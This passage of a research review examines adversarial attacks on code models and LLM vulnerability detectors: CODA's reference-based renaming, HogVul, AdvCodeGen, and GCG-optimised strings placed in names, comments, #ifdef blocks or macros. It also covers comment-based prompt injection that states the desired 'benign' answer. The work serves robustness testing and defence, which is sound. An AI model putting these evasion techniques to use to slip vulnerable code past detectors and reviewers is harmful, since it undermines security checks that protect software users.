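To choose new names, CODA uses FastText to turn names into vectors and calculates the similarity between each name in the program and each name in the references. It ranks all the pairs by similarity and works down the list. If `n` and `len` had a similarity of 0.6, `a` and `t` 0.5, and `n` and `t` 0.3, CODA would start by renaming `n` to `len`. It queries the victim model after each renaming and stops when the prediction is wrong or the list runs out.

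CODA tries the most similar names first, which is meant to keep the code natural and also makes the order independent of the model's confidence. ALERT, MHM and RNNS all need that confidence to choose their next step, while CODA only has to check whether the label has changed. It uses the probabilities once, to find the runner-up class. On a task with two labels, such as vulnerability prediction, it doesn't need them at all because there is only one other class. CODA's search could therefore work against a service that returns only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", although it was not tested that way.

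The drawback is that CODA gets no information from a failed attempt beyond the fact that it failed. It also chooses the structures before the names and never revisits them, so it can miss a new name that would have worked with a different loop. Tian and colleagues suggest improving it with backtracking and further rounds of changes.

### Why the same idea is easier with images

With images, an attacker can mix the input with a reference directly. If x is a photograph of a cat and r is a photograph of a dog, the blend is

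x′ = (1 − λ)x + λr,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 120 in the first photograph and 200 in the second becomes 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 200 = 128 when λ is 0.1. That is a change of 8, which the common limit of ε = 8 still allows. Every value of λ gives a valid image, so the attacker can look for the smallest one that changes the prediction.

An attacker can also start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping the prediction wrong. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, does this for images using only the model's labels.

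Neither method works for code. A mixture of 90% sorting function and 10% palindrome checker is not a program. Starting from the palindrome checker doesn't help either, because every permitted rewrite of it still checks for palindromes. The sorting function can be made more like the palindrome checker only through edits that preserve its behaviour, so some difference always remains. Its loops and names can be changed to match, but it still has to swap array elements. CODA therefore succeeds only if the model's prediction changes before the permitted edits run out, which happens when the prediction depends more on loops and names than on the code that does the sorting.

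In 2019, Quiring and colleagues attacked authorship attribution by moving programs towards another class. Their attack rewrites C++ code step by step, for instance by replacing one way of printing output with another, and can also insert patterns from the code of the developer it is meant to imitate. It chooses the steps with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of rewrites and devotes more of the search to those that have brought the classifier's score closer to the goal.

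CODA does something similar when it attacks authorship attribution, because its reference programs are then by another author. However, it uses whichever author the model ranks second, while Quiring and colleagues could choose the developer they wanted to imitate. Their attack also queries the model for a score throughout the search. CODA's success rates on this task, between 79% and 97%, are not comparable with the roughly 80% that Quiring and colleagues achieved for imitation, because CODA succeeds if the model predicts any wrong author.

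### Success rates

A later version of the CODA paper, which Tian and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in September 2023, covers fifteen victim models. The reported success rates are averages over ten repetitions.

| Victim model and task | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability prediction | 33.72% | 53.62% | 89.58% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.78% | 27.79% | 44.65% |
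| CodeBERT, authorship attribution | 44.44% | 35.78% | 79.05% |
| CodeBERT, functionality classification | 44.15% | 10.04% | 56.74% |
| CodeBERT, defect prediction | 71.59% | 65.15% | 95.18% |
| CodeBERT, average | 42.94% | 38.48% | 73.04% |
| GraphCodeBERT, average | 38.88% | 46.69% | 73.62% |
| CodeT5, average | 33.91% | 40.99% | 70.96% |

CODA had the highest success rate on every victim model. Averaged over all fifteen models, its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 38.6% for CARROT and 42.1% for ALERT, so the differences are about 34 and 30 percentage points. The paper's headline figures, 88.05% more faults revealed than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT, are relative gains.

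The attacks also fooled the models on different programs. For 30.68% of the programs, only CODA found an adversarial example. Only CARROT found one for 7.48%, and only ALERT for 2.88%. A tester who ran CODA alone would therefore miss adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the programs. Program length correlated only weakly with CODA's success (0.17).

The CodeT5 results call for some caution. The paper's table gives the same three rates for functionality classification and defect prediction (38.26% for CARROT, 35.37% for ALERT and 78.07% for CODA), although the two tasks use different data. With these rates, CODA's average on CodeT5 would be 78.9%, but the paper gives 70.96%, both in the table and in later experiments. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. For the averages to be right, the correct values for that row would have to be about 13.5%, 6.2% and 38.6%. These would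 fit functionality classification, where ALERT also did badly against the other two models. If so, CODA's rate on that task was about half what the table shows, though still well ahead of the others.

Six of the success rates that Tian and colleagues report for ALERT, those for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, clone detection and authorship attribution, match the original ALERT paper to two decimal places. ALERT's genetic algorithm makes random choices, so ten new runs would be unlikely to reproduce all six numbers exactly. Tian and colleagues may have taken them from the earlier paper. That would weaken the comparison a little, because the attacks might then have targeted separately trained copies of the victim models.

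### Queries and time

CODA made fewer queries than CARROT and ALERT on all three kinds of model. Against CodeBERT, it made 65.73% fewer than CARROT and 78.58% fewer than ALERT. The reductions were 34.07% and 75.31% against GraphCodeBERT, and 52.97% and 70.09% against CodeT5.

CODA was also the fastest attack overall, but comparing the paper's two versions suggests that its speed advantage depended on the model. The earlier version covers only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, so subtracting its totals from the later version's totals gives an estimate for CodeT5.

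| Time for all attacks | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT (10 models) | 159.19 hours | 198.89 hours | 39.59 hours |
| All three (15 models) | 290.87 hours | 374.51 hours | 196.96 hours |
| Difference: CodeT5 (5 models) | 131.68 hours | 175.62 hours | 157.37 hours |

On the first ten models, CODA took a quarter of CARROT's time. On CodeT5, it seems to have taken longer than CARROT, even though it made about half as many queries. The CodeT5 times come from subtracting the first ten models' times from the totals, which is valid only if those times stayed the same in both versions. That seems likely, since the success rates for those models are identical in both. CODA also does work besides querying the victim model, such as encoding the sampled programs and the 64 rewritten versions, but this work is the same for every victim model, so it is unclear why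 CodeT5 would account for 80% of CODA's total time.

### What makes the references useful

Tian and colleagues also tested CODA with parts removed or settings changed. Their results show how much its success depends on the choice of references. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks.

| References | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random training programs of any class | 30.83% | 29.49% | 26.75% |
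| 64 random programs from the runner-up class | 60.14% | 61.92% | 51.22% |
| The 64 most similar of 256 from that class | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| The single most similar of 256 from that class | 28.08% | 31.84% | 27.05% |

The second row comes from a test of the sample size. When CODA samples only 64 programs, it keeps them all, so similarity doesn't affect the choice. Taking references from the runner-up class roughly doubles the success rate compared with using random training programs. Choosing the most similar programs from that class adds another 12 to 20 percentage points. The class therefore matters more than similarity, at least for these models.

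With random references, CODA did worse than both CARROT and ALERT, so its lead over them comes from its choice of references, not from its rewrite rules or its way of ranking names. The number of available names doesn't explain the lead either, since 64 random programs also contain many names but helped much less.

A single well-chosen reference did about as well as 64 random ones. More references help because CODA is less likely to miss a useful name, although the gains shrink. On CodeBERT, the success rate rose from 28.08% with one reference to 46.33% with four, 61.07% with 16, 73.04% with 64 and 76.38% with 128. The sorting example, in which one reference is enough, is therefore not typical. Sampling more programs before the selection also helped only up to a point, raising the rate from 73.04% with 256 samples to 75.83% with 1,024.

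These settings can't have applied to every task. The training set for authorship attribution has 528 programs by 66 authors, or about eight per author, so no author could supply 64 references or 256 samples. Tian and colleagues say that a class might have too few programs but that this did not happen in their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. If CODA used only about eight references per program on this task, its high success rate there is even more striking.

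A second set of tests concerns the two kinds of change.

| Version of CODA | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| Structure changes chosen at random | 63.08% | 61.98% | 57.98% |
| No structure changes | 62.73% | 62.41% | 50.74% |
| No renaming | 35.14% | 26.24% | 38.21% |

Renaming contributes most, partly because every program has names to change, while many of the structure rules apply only to some programs. The structure changes add 10 to 20 points to the success rate, but only if they follow the references. Random structure changes did not help against CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, but they raised the success rate by seven points against CodeT5, which was more sensitive.

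Without structure changes, CODA only renames identifiers, as ALERT does, and it still beats ALERT by 62.73% to 38.48% on CodeBERT, 62.41% to 46.69% on GraphCodeBERT and 50.74% to 40.99% on CodeT5. This comparison is fairer than the one between the complete attacks. It suggests that programs from the runner-up class are a better source of names for fooling the victim model than a language model's suggestions, which fit what the code does. The victim model has learned to connect names from the runner-up class with a wrong answer.

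### Access to the training data

CODA is a black-box attack in the sense that it doesn't use the victim model's weights, but it takes its reference programs from the victim's training set. Many attackers won't have that set. For example, a company that sells a vulnerability detector has no reason to publish the code it trained its model on. This isn't a problem for someone testing their own model.

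An outside attacker might be able to use public code instead of the training data. They could send it to the victim model and use the programs that receive the other label as references. This would take a few hundred queries, but the same collection could serve for many attacks. It is unclear whether this would work as well. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose training programs to avoid giving the model anything it hadn't seen before, and they leave the use of test data as references to future work. The names from the training programs may be so effective precisely because the model was trained on them under the other label.

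CODA also works only on models that choose from a list of classes, because it takes its references from the runner-up class. A model that writes a comment for a program has no such class. Tian and colleagues tested this version of the attack only on classification. Duan and colleagues included CODA in their 2026 comparisons for clone detection and vulnerability detection, but used other attacks as baselines for code summarization.

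### A less favourable comparison

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CODA against six vulnerability detectors and found it far less effective than in the original tests. CODA, ALERT, CARROT and AACEGEN were baselines for the paper's own attack, also called AdvCodeGen, in which a large language model rewrites code according to 19 rules. One of the detectors was CodeBERT fine-tuned on Devign, which draws on the same two C projects as the vulnerability data in the original tests. The models had nearly the same accuracy, 63.78% in *AdvCodeGen* and 63.76% in the original tests, but CODA's success rates were very different.

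| Attack on CodeBERT, vulnerability prediction | Tian and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CODA | 89.58% | 29.75% |
| ALERT | 53.62% | 22.22% |
| CARROT | 33.72% | 4.07% |

All three attacks did much worse, so CODA alone can't be the cause. Jung and colleagues attacked only vulnerable functions, because they were studying attackers who want to hide a flaw. They also limited the attacks that change names and other tokens to 40 iterations, which could hurt CODA in particular. If a program has five identifiers and the references supply 200 names, the list contains 1,000 pairs, and 40 iterations cover only the first 4% of them. Those pairs contain the names most similar to the originals, which are probably the least likely to change the prediction.

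Jung and colleagues also removed test functions with a similarity above 0.95, to keep duplicated code from distorting the results. CODA relies on finding similar programs in the training set, so it may have lost some of its best references. They report using each baseline's published code, but they describe CODA as inserting dead code, which it doesn't do, so it is uncertain how closely their version matches the original.

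CODA was still narrowly the best of the four baselines on average. Over six models and two datasets, its success rate was 16.64%, compared with 16.09% for ALERT, 15.09% for AACEGEN and 11.44% for CARROT. It beat ALERT in eight of the twelve cases. AdvCodeGen averaged 51.18%, although CODA did better against GraphCodeBERT on the BigVul dataset (35.51% to 14.37%) and slightly better against CodeBERT on Devign. CODA had been about twice as successful as its rivals in another set of experiments, but it had almost no advantage here. Using reference programs may work well only when the attack is allowed many attempts and the training data contains close matches.

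If Jung and colleagues ran the published code unchanged, the comparison also gave CODA access to the training data, which its rivals didn't have. Jung and colleagues assume an attacker without that access, who would have had to find other references.

### Narrowing the search without references

Several later attacks use other information to limit the search. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) presents an attack that uses the model's attention to find the parts of a program that matter most to the prediction. ITGen, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses the results of failed attempts. Neither kind of guidance requires programs from another class.

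*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on vulnerability detectors that is closer to CODA. It also changes both names and structures, but it can switch back and forth between them. When too many rounds of changing names pass without lowering the model's confidence, the attack switches to structures, starting from the best program found so far, and later returns to names. CODA cannot revise the loops once it has settled on them.

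HogVul also uses probabilities to choose its structure changes, but they come from the program under attack. If sᵢ is the number of times that structure i occurs in it, the chance of selecting that structure is

P(i) = φ(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ φ(sⱼ),

where φ multiplies the count by 1.8 for loops, branches and other control flow and leaves it unchanged for everything else. In a program with three `for` loops, one `if`-`else` and four structures of other kinds, the weights are 5.4, 1.8 and 4. The attack then picks a `for` loop with probability 5.4 ÷ 11.2, or about 48%. A program with many `for` loops is therefore likely to have one rewritten, even if programs of the other class use `for` loops just as often. CODA would leave most of those loops alone. HogVul has to find out from the victim's confidence whether a rewrite helps, so it trades the need for training data for a need for scores.

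## Do the altered programs look natural?

Altered programs can look natural, depending mainly on where the attack gets its new names. Unlike small changes to an image, almost all changes to a program are visible. Nobody looking at a photograph will notice that a pixel value has gone from 120 to 125, but anyone comparing two versions of a program can see that `array` has become `ttypes`. The few exceptions include extra spaces at the end of a line and letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones. Other edits look natural if a developer reading the altered program wouldn't find it odd. That developer often has no original to compare it with, so may not notice that a name has changed.

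### Code has two audiences

*NATGEN* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two channels of information in source code. Compilers use the formal channel, which determines what the program does. People also rely on the natural channel, which includes variable names and comments. A semantics-preserving transformation can still make a program harder to read. For example, `while (sc.hasNext())` and `for (; sc.hasNext(); )` start equivalent loops, but a developer would normally write the first, because the second leaves two of the three parts of a `for` loop empty.

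Yang and colleagues designed ALERT around this distinction. They illustrate it with a short C function that a fine-tuned CodeBERT classified correctly:

```
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

MHM, which picks names at random from a fixed list, fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. ALERT, which uses a language model to generate names that fit the context, fooled it with `queue`. QMP is a protocol for controlling QEMU, one of the two projects in the dataset, so the longer name would make sense elsewhere in that code, but not for a buffer. `queue` is much closer in meaning, although a careful reviewer might still ask why a function called `buffer_empty` takes a `Buffer` called `queue`.

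Reviewers do object to bad names. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Tao and colleagues of two large software projects, Eclipse and Mozilla, and report that 21.7% of patches failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions. A reviewer who asks for a better name can also stop an attack without suspecting one, because the new name may restore the correct prediction.

### What developers thought of the changes

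Yang and colleagues asked four programmers, each with at least four years of experience, to rate altered versions of 100 C snippets of at most 200 tokens each. The programmers saw each altered version next to the original, with the changed variables highlighted, but did not know which attack had made the changes. They rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

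Tian and colleagues used almost the same design to evaluate CODA, which takes its new names from similar programs of another class. They sampled ten programs for each of their fifteen victim models and paired each program with one altered version from each of three attacks, giving 450 pairs. Their four raters had at least five years of experience and judged changes to structure as well as names.

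| Attack | Average in the ALERT study | Average in the CODA study |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 3.95 | about 4.5 |
| MHM, using ALERT's names | slightly lower than ALERT | not included |
| MHM | 2.18 or 1.86 | not included |
| CODA | not included | about 4.5 |
| CARROT | not included | 2.94 |

The ALERT paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results section. Both are well below ALERT's score, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. MHM did almost as well as ALERT when it used ALERT's list of names, which suggests that the list matters far more than the search method.

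All the raters in each study agreed on the broad ranking, which is some evidence that other developers would too. If developers were evenly split over whether ALERT or MHM looked more natural, four raters chosen at random would all favour ALERT only one time in 16. But four raters are too few to measure how much developers differ, and the scores themselves may depend on who is rating. ALERT's average was about half a point higher in the CODA study, which used different raters and a wider range of programs.

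We also can't tell from the scores how often an altered program would pass a code review, because nobody asked the raters whether they would accept the code. An average of 3.95 could mean that nearly every name received a 4, or that about three quarters received a 5 and the rest a 1. In the second case, a reviewer might object to one altered program in four. The highlighting makes the scores harder to interpret because it drew attention to names that a busy reviewer might have skipped. Showing the original may also have made a reasonable name look worse by comparison. But the highlighting spared the raters the work of finding the change.

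The choice of snippets in the ALERT study probably favoured the attacks. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the 196 short snippets that all three attacks had altered successfully and in which all three had renamed at least one of the same variables. Longer functions can need more changes, and several slightly odd names in one function may look more suspicious than one.

### Changes to loops and branches

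Tian and colleagues state that CODA's structure changes do not affect naturalness, but their study can't confirm this because each score covers the names and the structure together. A larger study, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such changes often do affect naturalness. The researchers collected ratings for 1,098 altered Java programs to learn which semantics-preserving transformations are realistic enough for testing models that repair bugs.

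Le-Cong and colleagues first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. They used the interviews to define a change as unnatural if it makes the original code less readable or breaks its coding conventions. Ten other developers, with one to seven years of experience, then applied this definition. Five of them judged each change, and they could see the surrounding method, file and project. The researchers called a change natural or unnatural only if at least four of the five agreed.

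| Type of change | Number | Natural | Unnatural | No clear agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Expressions, such as `a < b` to `b > a` | 140 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.7% |
| Statements, such as `for` to `while` | 104 | 25.0% | 65.4% | 9.6% |
| All | 1,098 | 58.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

Most of the statement changes looked unnatural. The figure is 65.4%, but the paper's summary gives 62.4%, apparently because it draws on an earlier count of 1,178 programs. In one example, the transformation swapped the two branches of an `if` statement and negated its condition. This turned a simple chain of `if`, `else if` and `else` into one `if` statement nested inside another, which four of the five raters thought was harder to read.

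This result doesn't directly contradict CODA's high scores. The statement changes include several that CODA doesn't use, such as swapping branches, and CODA favours structures that are common in its reference programs. Le-Cong and colleagues also asked whether the new version was worse than the original, a stricter test than whether it fits the context. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that every standard rewrite looks natural.

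Even ALERT, one of the two renaming methods in this study, can produce unnatural names. It renamed `v` to `V` in a Java method, which breaks the convention that variable names start with a lower-case letter. Le-Cong and colleagues also measured agreement among the raters using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.32. All five raters agreed on only about a third of the changes, so scores from a handful of people give a rough measure of how natural any single program looks.

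### Measuring naturalness automatically

The ratings took about 60 working hours and cost around 800 US dollars, far too much for an attack that tries hundreds of versions of each program. A cheaper option is to measure how predictable the code is to a language model. The usual measure is cross-entropy,

H(c) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where c is a piece of code with n tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable code. With logarithms to base 2, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the cross-entropy is 2. If an attack replaces the last token with a name whose probability is 1/1,024, that token contributes 10 bits and the cross-entropy rises to 4.33.

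Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used cross-entropy under a language model to check that the altered functions in their robustness experiments looked realistic. They tested ten kinds of edit and a random mix of them on C functions from Devign. Their language model predicted each token only from the one before it. Replacing the names of a function's parameters with random tokens was the only edit that raised the cross-entropy. Renaming the function itself did not raise it, perhaps because the function's name appears less often than its parameters do.

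Inserting code that never runs didn't raise the cross-entropy either, nor did pasting code from the training set into a comment. This reflects how cross-entropy is calculated more than how natural the edits look. If a function has 100 tokens averaging 3 bits each, adding 50 tokens of ordinary code averaging 2.5 bits lowers the overall average to (300 + 125) ÷ 150 = 2.83 bits. By this measure, the function has become more natural, although a reviewer may wonder why it contains code that does nothing. Each line of the added code is ordinary, and a model that scores only one token at a time can't detect that the code has no purpose.

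Another problem is that an altered program's cross-entropy depends heavily on the original program. Le-Cong and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two versions' scores, so an unusual program can score badly even if the edit is harmless. They therefore propose *relative naturalness change*, which compares the altered program's cross-entropy with the original's. By this measure, a change from 4.0 to 4.1 is minor and a change from 2.0 to 3.0 is large, even though a program scoring 3.0 is more predictable than one scoring 4.1.

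With probabilities from large language models, this measure separated natural from unnatural changes with an AUC of 0.7. This means that, given a random change of each kind, it rates the natural one as more natural 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to discard some of the worst candidates before people review the rest, but it can't replace human review.

Chakraborty and colleagues altered ordinary programs in six ways and trained a model, NatGen, to restore what the developer had written. It recovered the exact original for 99% of programs with inserted dead code but for only about 40% of those with renamed variables. For the other four kinds of change, the rate was at least 75%.

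The 99% probably overstates how easy dead code is to remove. The inserted blocks followed a simple pattern, such as a loop with the condition `i < i`, which is never true. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the result may be an artefact of this pattern and that more complex dead code could be harder to remove. For renaming, the 40% counts only the original names as correct, although there are often several good names for a variable. Any developer would recognise replacements like `var_1` as artificial, but that does not make the exact originals easy to recover. The model usually preserved the structure of these programs even when it chose other names.

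### Do natural changes make an attack weaker?

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks on three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The tasks were vulnerability detection, clone detection and code summarization.

| Attack | What it changes | Quality of the new names |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Names, using a language model's suggestions for the context | Best |
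| ACCENT | Names, using others with similar vectors | Second |
| MHM and WIR-Random | Names, chosen at random | Worst |
| StyleTransfer | Statements, for instance by adding log messages or swapping loop types | Does not rename variables |

None of the five attacks combined a high success rate, few queries and natural-looking results. The attack with the highest success rate usually made the most queries. The more successful attacks also often produced less natural code, partly because requiring natural names leaves an attack with fewer names to try. RNNS, for instance, did better without its limits on new names.

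However, an attack can improve on one of these measures without getting worse on the others. Du and colleagues found that renaming variables inside `for` and `if` statements was the most effective, so their attack, BeamAttack, groups variables by statement type and starts with the most promising groups. It succeeded more often than ALERT with fewer queries, and they report that the code remained natural. CODA also beat ALERT in its original tests, with a similar score from the raters. Unusual names don't guarantee success, since random strings did only about as well as ALERT's names in Wen and colleagues' greedy searches. The trade-off therefore depends on both how well an attack searches and how many names it can use.

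### Should an adversarial example have to look natural?

Yang and colleagues argue that naturalness is a fundamental requirement for adversarial examples, and they compare it to the limits on pixel changes in images. The comparison is only partly convincing, because limiting pixel changes also keeps an image's correct label from changing. For most code tasks, preserving the program's behaviour already does this, so naturalness is needed only to keep the change from looking suspicious.

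An attacker who wants to slip a vulnerability past both a detector and a human reviewer needs the altered program to look natural. Someone hiding malware from an automatic scanner may not, because the code might run without anyone reading it. Names also matter when the attacked model writes comments, because misleading names can change which comment is correct.

Unnatural programs can still be useful for testing a model. If renaming one variable changes the prediction, the model relies on that name, even if no developer would choose the replacement. Le-Cong and colleagues object that testers may waste time on faults users will rarely encounter. In their tests of seven program-repair systems, only 52.4% of the inputs that revealed a lack of robustness came from natural changes. Including the unnatural ones also changed how the systems compared with one another.

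However, natural changes made up 58.4% of the altered programs and 52.4% of the failures. If both percentages refer to the same tests, the other changes were only about 1.3 times as likely to cause a failure. Natural changes alone altered repair quality for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the system, although some of these repairs were better than before.

Requiring naturalness would also remove many tests. Statement changes applied to 71 of the 220 bugs in the study, but natural statement changes applied to only 18. A tester would lose less information by keeping all the valid programs and reporting the results for natural ones separately. The results for natural programs give a better idea of how the model will handle ordinary code, while the full set shows which irrelevant features can change its predictions.

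## Do these attacks work on large language models?

These attacks work on most of the large language models tested, but success depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has the model's gradients can often find identifier names that hide a vulnerability from it. Names computed on a different model usually work much less well, although other edits, such as added comments, transfer better. A few models have resisted fairly well, including GPT-5-mini against attacks developed on other models and Gemini 3 Pro against random renaming.

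### What changes when the model writes its answer

A generative model asked whether a function is vulnerable may answer with a word, a paragraph or a refusal. ALERT, MHM and RNNS need a confidence score, which the text alone doesn't provide, but CODA's search needs only a label, which an attacker can get by asking a yes-or-no question.

Attackers who run the model themselves can recover a score, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* uses

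J = log p(BENIGN) − log p(VULNERABLE),

where p is the probability of each answer. If "vulnerable" has a probability of 0.8 and "benign" 0.2, J is −1.39. Once an edit pushes J above 0, "benign" becomes the likelier answer. With this score, both gradient attacks and greedy searches work as they do on a classifier.

Calls to a commercial model cost too much for the longest searches. Wang and colleagues adapted CodeAttack to code search and ran it against Voyage-code-3 on 1,000 pairs of search queries and code. It made 10.8 million calls and raised the similarity within pairs by 5.2 points on average. Their own attack, which they computed on CodeT5+, raised it by 28.0 points with 1,000 calls.

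Free text also makes success harder to define. *Acoda* (2026) presents an attack that protects code from analysis by language models, so it counts a refusal as a success. GPT-4o refused in over 40% of cases. An attacker who wants a detector to pass vulnerable code gains nothing from a refusal, and *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion* counts refusals as failed attacks.

Attackers can also use comments, because a generative model may treat text in the code as part of its instructions. In that study, putting the desired answer in a comment, in the format the detector was supposed to use, worked 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The study reports this result separately because the attack exploits the answer format and reveals little about how well the model understands code.

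Large language models also accept far more code than CodeBERT, which is limited to 512 tokens. In the same study, function length correlated only weakly with the attack's success (between −0.17 and −0.02), so longer functions had little protection. Long context also lets an attacker influence the answer by changing code elsewhere in the input.

### HogVul and AdvCodeGen

HogVul and AdvCodeGen reveal little about the largest models. HogVul, by Yang and colleagues, attacks CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. It chooses names by particle swarm optimisation, in which each "particle" is one altered version of the program. Three influences determine how a particle changes next:

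new direction = w · (previous direction) + c₁ · (towards its own best version) + c₂ · (towards the swarm's best version).

The weights w, c₁ and c₂ change during the search. The direction determines which replacement names a particle is likely to adopt. If one version renames `copied` to `read_bytes` but the swarm's best version uses `total_read`, that version becomes more likely to switch to `total_read`.

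HogVul succeeded 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, which only inserts dead code. The paper's headline gain of 26.05% is the difference in percentage points between HogVul and the average of the other two. The gain is about 17 points over whichever of them did better in each case. The 26.05-point figure covers three of the four datasets mentioned in the abstract, because Yang and colleagues used the fourth to test the attack on unfamiliar code.

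AdvCodeGen, an attack by Jung and colleagues, uses a parser to find the loops, conditions and names in a function. GPT-4o-mini then applies a suitable rewriting rule from a set of 19, and the process repeats up to four times. The two largest models tested, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5, have only 3 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned both as vulnerability detectors. On the BigVul dataset, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time against StarCoder2 and 65.9% of the time against CodeGen2.5.

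During the attack, AdvCodeGen checks only that the new code parses. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini includes a requirement that all unit tests still pass, but neither vulnerability dataset has unit tests. Jung and colleagues therefore tested behaviour separately, on 160 short C++ programs from HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems with tests. After four rewrites, 153 programs compiled and 149 (93.1%) passed. The paper reports an average pass rate of 91.88% over the four stages, but its counts of passing programs (160, 147, 145 and 149) average 93.9%.

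At least one of the rules is unsafe as printed. It turns an `if` into a `switch` that runs the first branch only when the condition equals 1:

```
if (flags & 4) open(); else close();

switch (flags & 4) { case 1: open(); break; default: close(); }
```

If `flags` is 4, the condition in the first line evaluates to 4, which C treats as true, so that line calls `open()`, while the second calls `close()`. GPT-4o-mini may correct this when it applies the rule, but the parser would accept either version.

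The tests also can't show whether a vulnerability survives rewriting, because the HumanEval-X programs are meant to be correct. A language model might repair a flaw while changing the code around it. A detector that then labeled the code safe would be right, but AdvCodeGen would count this as a successful attack.

It is also unclear how much the rules contribute. With a single round of renaming to names such as `var1`, GPT-4o-mini fooled StarCoder2 on BigVul 46.4% of the time, while ALERT, which tries many names, succeeded 0.66% of the time. Either ALERT was at a disadvantage in this set-up or GPT-4o-mini changed more than the names. Asking GPT-4o-mini to transform the code without any of the 19 rules worked 33.9% of the time on average, compared with 51.2% for the full attack.

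### Optimised names and random names

A model can do well in a test of random renaming and still be easy to attack. Random renaming measures ordinary robustness, or how often the model errs when names are changed arbitrarily, while an optimised attack searches for the names most likely to cause an error. Suppose each random renaming of a function has a 5% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. One attempt will usually fail, but the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

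*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion* compares the two on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Its attack uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which, like HotFlip, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. GCG uses ten example functions to search for one string that works on many. The attack then puts the string in a variable name, a comment, a disabled `#ifdef` block, the name of an unused macro or a branch that never runs.

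The researchers computed the strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and reused them on six other models. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model found before the attack and the share of those that each change hid. The last column counts a vulnerability as hidden if any of the five changes hid it.

| Model | Found before | Name | Comment | `#ifdef` | Macro | Dead branch | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
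| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 44.0% |

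Random names succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, depending on the model. The borrowed names succeeded 1.3% to 34.7% of the time, so they were not much better, and on StarCoder2 and CodeAstra they seem to have been worse. Optimisation made a much larger difference in comments, where random tokens worked 13.2% of the time and the optimised string worked 91.5% of the time.

Names optimised on the model under attack itself can be far more effective. They raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 85.4% on CodeAstra and from 26.9% to 92.6% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They reached only 16.3% on StarCoder2, so access to gradients doesn't guarantee success. Computing one such name for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 20 hours on a single high-end GPU.

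GPT-5-mini was clearly the hardest to fool. Using names computed on the larger Qwen model raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%, so a weak source model doesn't seem to explain its resistance. How well it would resist a direct attack is unknown, because outsiders have no access to its gradients. GPT-5-mini also labelled 54% of harmless functions vulnerable, and a model that often answers "vulnerable" may be harder to push towards "benign". This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra labelled 70% of harmless functions vulnerable and was easy to fool.

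### How attacks carry over to other models

Attacks on small code models had already been shown to transfer to large language models in 2023. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* used the attack by Srikant and colleagues to alter programs so they would fool a small seq2seq model, then gave the altered programs to large language models. A significant proportion fooled those models too.

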